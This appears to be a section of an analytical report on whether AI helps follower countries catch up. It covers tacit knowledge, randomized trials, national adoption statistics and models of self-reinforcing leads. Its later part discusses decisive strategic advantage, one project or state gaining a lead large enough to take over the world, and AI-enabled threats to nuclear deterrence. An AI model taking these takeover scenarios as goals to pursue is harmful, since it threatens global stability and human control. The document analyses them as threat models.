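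Technical papers omit a lot of tacit knowledge, and AI agents can recover some of it. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* knowledge covers details, such as code borrowed from another paper, that authors leave out because they expect readers to know earlier work. *Somatic* knowledge comes from practice, such as recognizing from a training log that something is wrong. *Collective* knowledge is a community's habits, such as the usual way to prepare a dataset.

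The agent looks for each kind in a different place. It reads the papers that the target paper cites, along with their code, and marks which parts it can reuse, which it can adapt and which it must write from scratch. It then runs its program, studies the errors and scores, and makes repairs. Finally, it reproduces groups of similar papers and notes which practices recur. On 40 recent papers, the resulting programs came within about 10 percent of the original code's performance on average.

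This is good evidence that practice in software can replace some of the advice a follower would otherwise need from experienced people. But Li and colleagues count knowledge as tacit only if the agent can recover it from other papers, their code or its own test runs. They took their three terms from the sociologist Harry Collins, who used "somatic" for bodily skills such as balancing on a bicycle. Their definition excludes knowledge that exists only in an engineer's hands or a supplier's workshop, such as how to polish a mirror, which an agent can't learn by running a program.

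The United States struggled to remake Fogbank, a nuclear-warhead material, because the surviving records lacked some of the necessary knowledge. AI could have searched those records quickly, but the engineers would still have had to experiment with the material. If an AI system had recorded the original staff's work, the engineers might have had less to rediscover. Those recordings would have been valuable to a spy, so AI that helps a leader preserve tacit knowledge may also make that knowledge easier to steal.

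### Laboratories and factories

The best evidence on whether AI helps people with practical work comes from randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI. Their results are mixed, and most of them tested models that are now well out of date.

In a trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a sequence of biology tasks over several weeks. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with almost 7 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. So few people finished that a useful benefit could have gone undetected, but the results do not suggest that written advice makes up for a lack of lab practice.

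Trials with programmers have found both gains and losses in productivity. In three field experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks. The less experienced ones gained most, which is encouraging for followers. But in a study by the research group METR in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI on projects they knew well, though they believed it had made them faster. METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools but could not get a reliable estimate, because many programmers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

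AI can shorten physical development if it helps engineers choose better experiments, even when each experiment takes as long as before. If each attempt takes t months to test and succeeds with probability p, the average time to success is t/p. A chipmaker that waits three months for each wafer and succeeds one time in five needs 15 months on average. If AI raises the success rate to two in five, the average falls to 7.5 months. But the size of any such improvement is a guess, and it may be small for a follower with few experimental results for an AI system to learn from.

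The same shortage of data limits what AI can do for factory yields. A model might find the cause of faulty memory chips in thousands of measurements that no engineer has time to read. But those measurements come from running the factory, so a leader that makes more chips has more data. A follower also needs suitable equipment before it can act on the model's results. Chinese chipmakers can't buy EUV machines, for example, so a correct recommendation to use one wouldn't save them any time.

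### Who gets the tools first

Leaders in AI usually have the best tools first, but followers soon get tools that are nearly as good. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that when DeepSeek released its open-weight V4 model in April 2026, the company estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier. The American government's testers estimated eight months. A delay of either length hardly matters to someone copying a jet engine over ten years, but it matters much more in AI itself, where the delay is about as long as the lead.

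A follower may also be unable to afford as much AI help. In October, OpenAI's typical researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices. At that rate, a laboratory of 100 researchers would spend $240,000 a day. A laboratory short of chips may also have to choose between running agents and training models. EconoTimes reports that the typical researcher in a survey would rather lose 40 percent of the team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, than lose the agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a laboratory without good agents would be at a serious disadvantage.

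However, the work that agents do best favors followers. A follower knows that the technology works and can compare its own version with the original, whereas a leader has to decide what is worth trying. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' research judgment. Followers' advantage may be temporary, because AI is already useful for more than copying. In October 2026, OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model.

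In the earlier model of imitation and research, AI could make copying faster without helping the follower catch up. In the model's basic example, the follower settles six months and 6 points behind. Suppose AI makes the follower's copying and research 25 percent faster. If the leader doesn't speed up, the lag falls to four months. If AI also doubles the leader's speed, the lag returns to six months and the gap grows to 12 points.

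### What a study of national catch-up would need

None of these benchmarks and trials measures whether AI makes one country catch up with another sooner. They mostly test agents or individuals on tasks that take hours or weeks, and most don't include a leader that keeps advancing.

A direct test could give engineering teams in a follower country the same job, such as reproducing a foreign pump or sensor that they can't currently make, and let chance decide which teams may use AI. It would record how long each team took to match the original's performance, reliability and cost. A working prototype wouldn't be enough. Because the teams' times would vary a lot, the study would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of teams in each group is

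n ≈ 16(σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the spread of the teams' times and Δ is the effect to detect, both on a logarithmic scale. If σ is 0.5 and AI cuts the time by a quarter, the study needs about 48 teams in each group, and each might need a year or more. It would also have to run a similar trial with teams in the leading country working on new products, because the lag depends on both sides.

Governments are unlikely to allow such a trial for weapons or advanced chips. Researchers could instead compare industries before and after capable open-weight models became available. If AI helps copying, followers should gain most where the work is largely written down and easy to test on a computer, and least where it depends on furnaces, machine tools and manual skill. Researchers would have to separate any such gains from the effects of subsidies, export controls and the leader's own use of AI. They would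 also have to wait, because AI agents have been capable of this work for only a year or two, and a follower that began copying a jet engine with their help in 2026 may not finish until well into the 2030s.

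## How quickly AI comes into use across countries

AI has come into use faster than most earlier technologies. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimated that over 1.2 billion people had used AI tools less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet reached that many people in about 2006, some 15 years after the first website. But the countries where most people use AI are mostly not the ones that build the best models. The number of people who have used AI is also a poor measure of how much they do with it.

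### Who counts as a user

Microsoft measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) gives its latest figures, for April to June 2026. The worldwide share was 18.8 percent, or about a billion people. The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 73.3 percent, followed by Singapore with 64.3 percent. South Korea had 40.6 percent, up 15 percentage points in a year. The United States ranked 21st with 33.0 percent, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

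These figures are Microsoft's estimates. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company starts with anonymized records from its own software and adjusts them for people who use other devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that the figures for some countries are regional averages. The newsletter AIport objects that when most users in a country refuse to share data, Microsoft blends that country's figure with the global average, which hides real differences. A gap of two or three points between countries therefore means little.

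The Anthropic Economic Index measures use of one product, Claude. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score above 1 means more use per working-age person than the world average. *Claude AI Usage by Country* (2026) lists scores of 4.90 for Israel, 4.19 for Singapore and 3.69 for the United States. Anthropic reports that India has the second-largest share of Claude use, at 5.8 percent. India's score is still far below 1 because it has more than a sixth of the world's working-age people.

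The United States does much better on this index than on Microsoft's. In late 2025 Americans were about 1.7 times as likely as the average person to use AI, but they used Claude 3.7 times as much as expected from their population. In Singapore the two figures were much closer, at 3.7 and 4.2. Americans who use AI may use it more heavily, or they may just be more likely to choose Claude.

Official surveys of businesses use other definitions. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, counts a firm as a user if it has any of several kinds of AI, including older ones such as image recognition. By that count, 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. Denmark led with 42 percent, although it ranked 20th in the world on Microsoft's measure of individual use. A survey's wording can affect the result as much as the year does. In 2025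 the US Census Bureau found that about 10 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. When it began asking about use in any part of the business, the share rose to about 17 percent.

### High use without a frontier model

Microsoft has also estimated how far each country's best model is behind the frontier. CTech reports that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as the frontier. The best Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, came out about six weeks after GPT-5 but counts as 5.3 months behind it. The 5.3 months must therefore be roughly the time the frontier took to rise from the Chinese model's level of performance to GPT-5's.

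The table combines these estimates, listed in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), with the shares of people using AI given in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

| Country | Best model's distance from the frontier, 2025 | People aged 15 to 64 using AI, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 months | 31.3% |
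| China | 5.3 months | Below 30.2% |
| South Korea | 5.9 months | 37.1% |
| France | 7.0 months | 47.8% |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 months | 42.2% |
| Canada | 7.8 months | 37.3% |
| Israel | 11.6 months | 38.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | No model in the top 200 | 70.1% |
| Singapore | No model in the top 200 | 63.4% |
| Norway | No model in the top 200 | 48.6% |

China and the United States, the two countries closest to the frontier, had the lowest AI use of the ten. The table shows that a country can use AI widely without building any of the leading models. It doesn't follow that building models reduces use, since those two countries are huge and varied, while Singapore is a single rich city.

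The American ranking of 21st may be less alarming than it looks, even if Ding is right that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology fastest. The ranking counts people, so a person who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as an engineer who runs agents all day. Ding's argument concerns how far a technology changes production, which depends much more on users like the engineer.

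### First use and deep use

Software development offers the clearest sign of deep use. Microsoft reports that programmers uploaded code to the GitHub website 78 percent more often in early 2026 than a year before. AI agents were involved in 83,000 requests to add code in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. More uploads don't necessarily mean more useful software, since an agent can produce a lot of code that nobody needs. But the 28-fold rise in requests involving agents means that many programmers now work differently.

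Evidence from other kinds of work is weaker and comes mostly from companies that sell AI. In Microsoft's 2026 survey of people who use AI at work, 58 percent said they were producing work they could not have done a year earlier. Only 26 percent thought their leaders clearly agreed on an AI strategy, according to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026). The share who thought so was 24 percent in Singapore, which ranks second in the world for use. Without agreement among leaders, employees can still start using a chatbot, but they can't redesign their company around it.

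Microsoft told investors in October that daily users of its Copilot assistant had grown more than fivefold, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026). *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers who pay for Copilot by usage rose more than 75 percent in one quarter. These figures show that firms are buying more AI, but not whether they have changed what their staff do or produce more with the same number of people.

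Firms can take decades to reorganize around a new technology. At first, many factories that switched to electricity used one large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The large gains came much later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but changes none of its procedures is at a similar early stage.

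### Rich and poor countries

Microsoft reports a widening gap in AI use between the Global North, its term for the richer countries, and the Global South. The gap has grown in percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates has hardly changed.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
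| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Over this period the number of users per 100 people grew by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South, so the relative gap between them barely changed. A widening gap in percentage points is normal early on, when a technology is gaining users quickly, and it has to narrow eventually if the leading countries approach 100 percent.

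The Global South gained about 3 percentage points in the last year, and at that pace it would need about four years to reach the North's present level. Gaps within countries can be just as wide. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026) reports that 32.9 percent of working-age people in American metropolitan counties use AI, but only 16.2 percent in rural ones, the same share as in the Global South.

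Rich and poor countries may differ more in how much they use AI than in when they first use it, as they did with earlier technologies. Anthropic warned in 2025 that the benefits of AI might concentrate in already rich countries, reversing the recent convergence in incomes. It based this warning on patterns in the use of Claude, and any such effect on national incomes is too early to see.

### Why AI spreads fast, and what slows it

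People can start using AI with equipment they already own. A person needs only a phone and a connection to use a chatbot, whereas electric light required a town to have a power station, cables and new wiring in every house. The heavy equipment for AI sits in data centers, often in another country, and when a developer improves its model, every user gets the improvement at once. Misra and colleagues found that use can jump within weeks of a major launch, as it did after DeepSeek's in early 2025.

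Because AI depends on existing equipment, it spreads more slowly where that equipment is missing. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they would need to use it. About 90 percent of people in the Global North are online, compared with 66 percent in the Global South. Dividing each region's AI users in early 2026 by its internet users gives about 31 percent for the North and 23 percent for the South. If the South had the North's internet access and AI use among people online stayed the same, the share of its whole population using AI would rise from 15.4 to about 21 percent, closing nearly half of the gap with the North. That is probably too optimistic, because the last people to get online tend to be poorer and less educated than those already online.

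Language also affects how much a country uses AI. Malawi and Laos use it less than their incomes and internet access would predict, and Microsoft attributes this to a shortage of training text in their main languages. Better models can remove this obstacle quickly. On a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-4o scored only 9 points lower. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. The share of people in Japan who use AI rose by a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and use in South Korea surged after GPT-5 improved in Korean. The timing suggests that better performance in these languages helped, though Japan also introduced new national AI policies around then.

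Skills are harder to improve from abroad. Microsoft estimates that 70 percent of people in the Global North have basic digital skills, compared with 48 percent in the Global South. Governments can also delay adoption, as Italy did when it blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over data protection.

### Chinese models in American firms

AI can also spread from a follower to the leader. An investigation published by the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China found that American firms, from startups to Fortune 500 companies, were adopting Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It found that firms chose these models because they cost little, are easy to adapt and perform nearly as well as the leading American ones.

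IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. A model six months behind the frontier may be good enough to summarize a phone call, and in that case a cheaper model is the better choice.

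Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so this use doesn't appear in sales figures. The investigation doesn't establish how common it is. The committees examined only three companies closely, the third being Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and they concede that much of the use is hard to track.

The chairs fear dependence and compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove that equipment from American networks. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, which is a real effort but much less than rebuilding a phone network. The risk may grow if Chinese developers charge more for later models, and some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

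### How short AI's adoption lag is

The length of AI's adoption lag depends on when we say AI was invented. The internet's lag averaged six years, and the long-run trend would predict about four for a technology invented in the last decade. Counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI reached many countries within months, and three years later Microsoft had estimates of its use in 147 economies. But economists date the internet from 1983, long before most people had heard of it. If we similarly date today's AI from the transformer design of 2017, its lag is at least five years, close to the internet's. AI therefore spread to other countries much sooner after its invention than railways, telephones or computers did, but perhaps no sooner than the trend would predict.

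A short lag for AI also isn't evidence that AI shortens the lags of other technologies. AI spread quickly because phones, networks and data centers were already in place, an advantage most machines don't have. To show that AI speeds up the spread of irrigation pumps, for example, researchers would have to find that pumps arrive sooner where farmers use AI, after accounting for income and prices. A farmer in Malawi with a phone can ask a new AI model how to install a solar pump on the day the model is released, but still has to pay for the pump.

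## When faster research gives the leader a larger advantage

A country can use AI widely and still fall further behind the country that builds the best models, if those models speed up research so much that the leader's advantage helps it get further ahead. Gan's model of imitation and research leaves out this possibility. Earlier technologies are a poor guide to it because having a better battleship did not help a country design the next one.

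### Short leads and fast take-offs

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the length of a lead in AI matters only relative to the length of the "take-off," the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A leader two months ahead would finish a one-week take-off before anyone else started, but the same lead would matter little if the take-off lasted 30 years. A leader that finished alone might gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world.

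To judge how long leads usually are, Bostrom listed six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | Leader | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months |
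| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

With delays like these, two projects would almost certainly not go through take-off at the same time if it lasted days or weeks, but several could if it lasted decades. The list is short, though, and its smallest delays are between rival programs that were already under way and happened to finish close together, so they are weak evidence of how fast a follower can copy.

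The hard case is a take-off of about a year. Bostrom imagined a leader with a six-month lead that needs nine months to reach the "crossover," where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader then reaches superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover. The follower stays six months behind throughout, but the capability gap becomes enormous because the leader's progress speeds up first.

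*Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to the book, includes a skeptical reply from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world, so bigger groups overtake it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely, and expected the team to sell or lease its technology instead, because a technology is worth more when more people use it.

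This argument is stronger for companies than for countries, because a country that already produces a quarter of the world's output would only need to triple its productivity to match all the others combined.

### Whether a lead survives the speed-up

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's view that progress would be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that one project might still gain a decisive advantage. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times as fast, and a lead of less than four months when it is 100 times as fast.

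A project could build such a lead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined, by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's. Kokotajlo expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, because people would still be doing them. He estimated a 30 percent or greater chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over.

The numbers in the argument are imprecise. Kokotajlo equated a six-month lead with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but six months at 10 to 100 times the pace equals 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times as fast for six months to equal 30 years.

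Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his original argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two projects each gain 100 ideas a month, mostly from published research, and the leader also has 300 secret ideas, the follower is three months behind. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, each project gains 1,000 ideas a month, and the same 300 secret ideas put the leader only nine days ahead. The leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three months ahead.

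How much the lead shrinks depends on where the leader's progress comes from. If both projects rely entirely on their own ideas, they are like identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If nine-tenths of their progress instead comes from outside advances that help both equally, like a wind pushing both cars, the lead in seconds becomes much smaller.

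Kokotajlo concluded that the 2019 argument was wrong, but still thought a short lead could be decisive if the leader kept it. He thought a company that did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start would probably be far enough ahead. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. The two therefore disagreed more about companies than about countries.

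### What a year is worth

*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the science of finding submarines would have advanced as much as it would have in a century at the old pace. The US Navy is planning twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on staying hidden. Before the last of them first went to sea, the science would be 50 years ahead of where planners would have expected it to be at the end of the submarine's life.

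For a country one year behind, the effect depends on whether it stays one year behind.

| | Pace of research | Lead in time | Lead in years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | Normal | 1 year | 1 year |
| Follower stays a year behind | 10 times normal | 1 year | 10 years |
| Leader has only the same secrets as before | 10 times normal | 5 weeks | 1 year |

If research becomes ten times faster, a leader that stays a year ahead gets ten times as much from its lead as before. But if the leader only keeps its old stock of secrets, it gets no more than before, and the follower can catch up in five weeks. Alarming and reassuring forecasts can therefore both assume the same tenfold speed-up.

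Ten years of extra science also takes time to turn into better equipment. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, said that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on "the assimilation process." A navy has to choose a sensor, buy it, install it and train crews to use it. If that takes eight years, the navy gets no advantage at sea from a design that is a decade ahead until those eight years have passed.

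### When a lead feeds itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a mathematical model of when a lead shrinks and when it grows by itself. The report, for the research organization RAND, covers two economies competing in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do any work people can. It tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap T is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap U is how much more the leader uses it, and the hardware gap H is how much more computing equipment the leader has. In slightly simplified form,

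change in T per year = bU − d₁T

change in U per year = rT − d₂U − brake

change in H per year = mY − d₃H.

Each d is a decay rate, the share of a gap that would close each year if nothing else happened. For example, imitation closes the technology gap. The number b measures how much the leader's AI improves because the leader uses it more and learns from the results, and r measures how much more widely AI is used when it improves. Y is the gap in income, and m is how strongly extra income goes into extra hardware. The brake applies only when the leader tries to use more AI than its hardware can run. Each equation also includes a temporary head start, which lasts three months to two years and then fades.

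The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader is about twice as far along and a gap of 1.4 means about four times. With a decay rate of 0.14 and no feedback, the technology gap halves in

ln 2 / 0.14 = 5 years.

Feedback works against this decay. A technology gap of T can sustain a deployment gap of rT/d₂, because at that size better technology widens the gap in use exactly as fast as the gap decays. That deployment gap can in turn sustain a technology gap of

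br/(d₁d₂) × T.

If the fraction is less than 1, each trip around the loop leaves a smaller gap than before, and the lead dies away. If it is more than 1, each trip leaves a larger gap. When hardware is plentiful, a lead therefore feeds itself if

b × r > d₁ × d₂.

If the decay rates are 0.14 for technology and 0.20 for deployment, their product is 0.028. The gap closes if the two feedbacks are 0.15 each, because their product, 0.0225, is below 0.028, but it widens if they are 0.20 each, which raises the product to 0.04.

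Solving the equations also shows how fast the gaps shrink or grow. With feedbacks of 0.15, the gaps eventually halve every 41 years, compared with every five years for technology alone. So feedback too weak to make a lead permanent can still make it last for decades. With feedbacks of 0.20, the gaps double every 21.5 years. The two cases would be hard to tell apart at first, since after ten years the gaps would be about 16 percent smaller in one and 38 percent larger in the other.

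A shortage of hardware changes the loop. The leader can then increase its use of AI only by building more chips and data centers, which it pays for out of its extra income. If investment responds quickly, the condition becomes

b × m > d₁ × (d₃ − m).

If b stays at 0.20 and d₁ at 0.14, the hardware gap decays at 0.20, and m is 0.05, then the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.021. The learning effect that widened the gap when hardware was plentiful no longer does so. If the leader doubles m to 0.1, the left side rises to 0.02, the right side falls to 0.014, and the gap widens again. Sytsma's ceiling for m is 0.1, which corresponds to putting an extra 10 percent of national output into AI hardware every year, a wartime-scale effort. A hardware shortage can slow a leader down, but a leader rich enough to build the hardware it lacks can turn the shortage into a barrier for the follower.

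### Why most of the simulated leads grew

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Quantity | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap's own yearly rate | −0.30 (closing) to +0.50 (growing) | Aging of past research; estimates of AI speeding up AI research |
| Decay of the deployment gap | 0.09 to 0.36 | Spread of smartphones |
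| Decay of the hardware gap | 0.10 to 0.37 | Time to build chip factories and data centers |
| Learning from use (b) | 0 to 1 | No data |
| Effect of quality on use (r) | 0 to 1 | No data |
| Income into hardware (m) | 0.003 to 0.1 | Present cloud spending up to wartime effort |
| AI's productivity compared with a person's | 1 to 16 times | Longer working hours and a guess at efficiency |

Between 76 and 80 percent of the runs diverged, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the divergent runs that stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's after 20 years.

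In this model, the length of the head start had almost no effect on whether the gap closed. With fast investment, about a fifth of runs converged whether the leader began three months or two years ahead. A longer head start did make large gaps more common, raising the share of 100-fold gaps from 46 to 62 percent.

The ranges chosen for the parameters largely determine these percentages, so they don't estimate how likely each outcome is. About five-eighths of the range for the technology gap's own rate is above zero, and in the model any value above zero makes the lead grow without limit. The other terms could determine the outcome in only about 38 percent of runs, and a little over half of those converged. The ranges for b and r also favor a self-reinforcing lead. With decay rates of 0.14 and 0.20, about 87 percent of random draws would satisfy the condition for one.

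The positive rates represent AI that speeds up AI research, and 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps came from runs with positive rates. Sytsma derived the top value of 0.50 by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The last fraction is a guess, and the top value depends heavily on it. If only a tenth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the top value would be about 0.2.

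The derivation is also weak because it gives the leader a fixed amount of extra growth each year, while the model uses the result as a rate at which the gap multiplies. If the leader starts with technology 65 percent better than the follower's, fixed extra growth of 0.5 a year makes it about 20 times better after five years. If the gap instead multiplies at a rate of 0.5 a year, the leader's technology is about 440 times better. The runs with the fastest divergence therefore assume far more than their evidence supports.

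The more informative cases may be the 82 runs, about 2 percent of the total, that reached a 100-fold gap even though the technology gap tended to close by itself. In 80 of them, the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware. According to Sytsma's own summary of the report, this group took a median of about 14.5 years to reach a 100-fold gap, compared with about 10 years for runs in which AI sped up its own improvement, though some of the latter took only three.

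### How much a follower can do

Sytsma then let the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial," slowed the leader's research and limited its hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment," kept the leader's AI out of other markets. The table covers only runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, and shows how many stayed below it for 20 years.

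| Policy | Runs where the technology gap grows by itself | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak version | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, strong version | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak version | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, strong version | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial failed against AI that sped up its own improvement partly because the policies Sytsma chose were small. Even the strong version lowered the technology gap's yearly rate by only 0.06, when that rate could be as high as 0.50.

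Against a self-growing technology gap, strong denial worked in about a quarter of runs if it began early, about twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results for the weaker policies fit this conclusion well, but in the runs without a self-growing gap, strong denial worked about equally well from a range of early starting points. Greater strength also made a large difference in those runs, raising the success rate from 30 to 93 percent.

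A real follower might be unable to carry out either policy. Denial resembles American controls on chip exports, but the United States is the leader, and it can impose those controls because it and its allies make the equipment. China can't keep Nvidia's chips from American companies. The simulations show what would happen if a follower could slow the leader down, but they don't show how it would do so.

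### Relaxing the assumptions

The model's strongest assumption is that AI can replace all human labor. If so, more AI always means more output, because no task has to wait for a person. Current systems are far from being able to replace all human labor, as the failures of OpenAI's research agents show.

Sytsma also modeled people and AI as only partial substitutes. If AI already supplies nine times as much labor as people do, 10 percent more AI labor raises total effective labor by about 9 percent when the two are perfect substitutes, and by about 7.5 percent when they are partial substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 2). The gain is smaller still if people remain essential to more of the work. Sytsma finds that partial substitution can weaken the feedback and change the timing but doesn't rule out a self-reinforcing lead.

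Imitation matters more. In the basic model, the follower closes the same share of the gap each year, however wide the gap is. Sytsma notes that if this share rose with the gap, fewer leads would be self-reinforcing, and those that were would level off at a very large but finite size instead of growing forever.

The earlier example shows how large the lead can become. With feedbacks of 0.20 and a deployment decay rate of 0.20, the gap stops widening when the technology decay rate reaches 0.20. Suppose that rate starts at 0.14 and rises by 0.02 for each unit of the gap, T. The gap then levels off at 3, which makes the leader's technology about 20 times as good as the follower's. If the rate rises by 0.06 instead, the gap levels off at 1, or about 2.7 times as good. The size of the lead therefore depends on how much faster followers copy as they fall further behind, which nobody has measured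 for AI.

Imitation could also weaken as the gap grows. Benhabib and Spiegel found this for countries with too little schooling, and Bostrom compared such a follower to a cyclist who has fallen too far behind the leader to ride in the slipstream. If so, the model's constant rate would overstate how much the follower gains from imitation.

Construction time limits both sides. According to Sytsma's sources, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data center takes 15 months to 5.5 years. A leader six months ahead can't turn its advantage into a new chip factory before the follower has the same AI, unless the AI also makes building much faster. The leader could still run better software on the chips it already has, so its lead in cyberattacks or AI research could grow long before its lead in tanks or factories.

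### What a leader could do with its lead

Even a huge economic lead doesn't give a country power over a rival that can destroy its cities. This is why Brow counts the American lead in atomic bombs as over once the Soviet Union could retaliate, although the Soviets still had far fewer weapons. A weapon kept for retaliation only has to survive an attack and get past the attacker's defenses, so it can be less modern than the attacker's weapons.

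Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, argues that superintelligence would overcome even a nuclear deterrent. It compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's 20- to 30-year lead in military technology over Iraq in 1991. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. With a similar military advantage, Aschenbrenner argues, a country could use better sensors to find the quietest submarines, send swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. If AI improved itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough. He concedes that unknown obstacles could slow this down.

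The Gulf War is weak evidence for the claim about nuclear weapons, because Iraq had none. An army that loses 99 percent of its tanks has lost the war, but a country with 200 nuclear warheads could lose 99 percent of them and still destroy two cities. An attacker therefore needs near-perfect success on the first try, with methods it can't fully test beforehand.

If a country has twelve submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the attacker has only a 28 percent chance of finding them all. With a 99 percent chance for each, that rises to 89 percent, which still leaves about a one-in-nine chance of missing at least one. A tenfold improvement in sensors might therefore help an attacker track submarines without making an attack safe.

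The danger is greater if the leader can also build weapons much more cheaply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. A leader could then afford enough sensors, missiles and defenses to make a disarming strike realistic, while a country with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures in time. This forecast depends on AI improving manufacturing as well as research, and trials of AI in physical production give it little support so far.

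A larger advantage also requires the lead to last until the equipment is in place. Suppose AI designs a network of sensors that can find every submarine, but installing it takes four years. A rival six months behind would have the same design three and a half years before the network was finished. It could use that time to work out how to hide its submarines from the sensors, or to put more of its missiles on land.

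## How to forecast the length of a lead, and why forecasts miss

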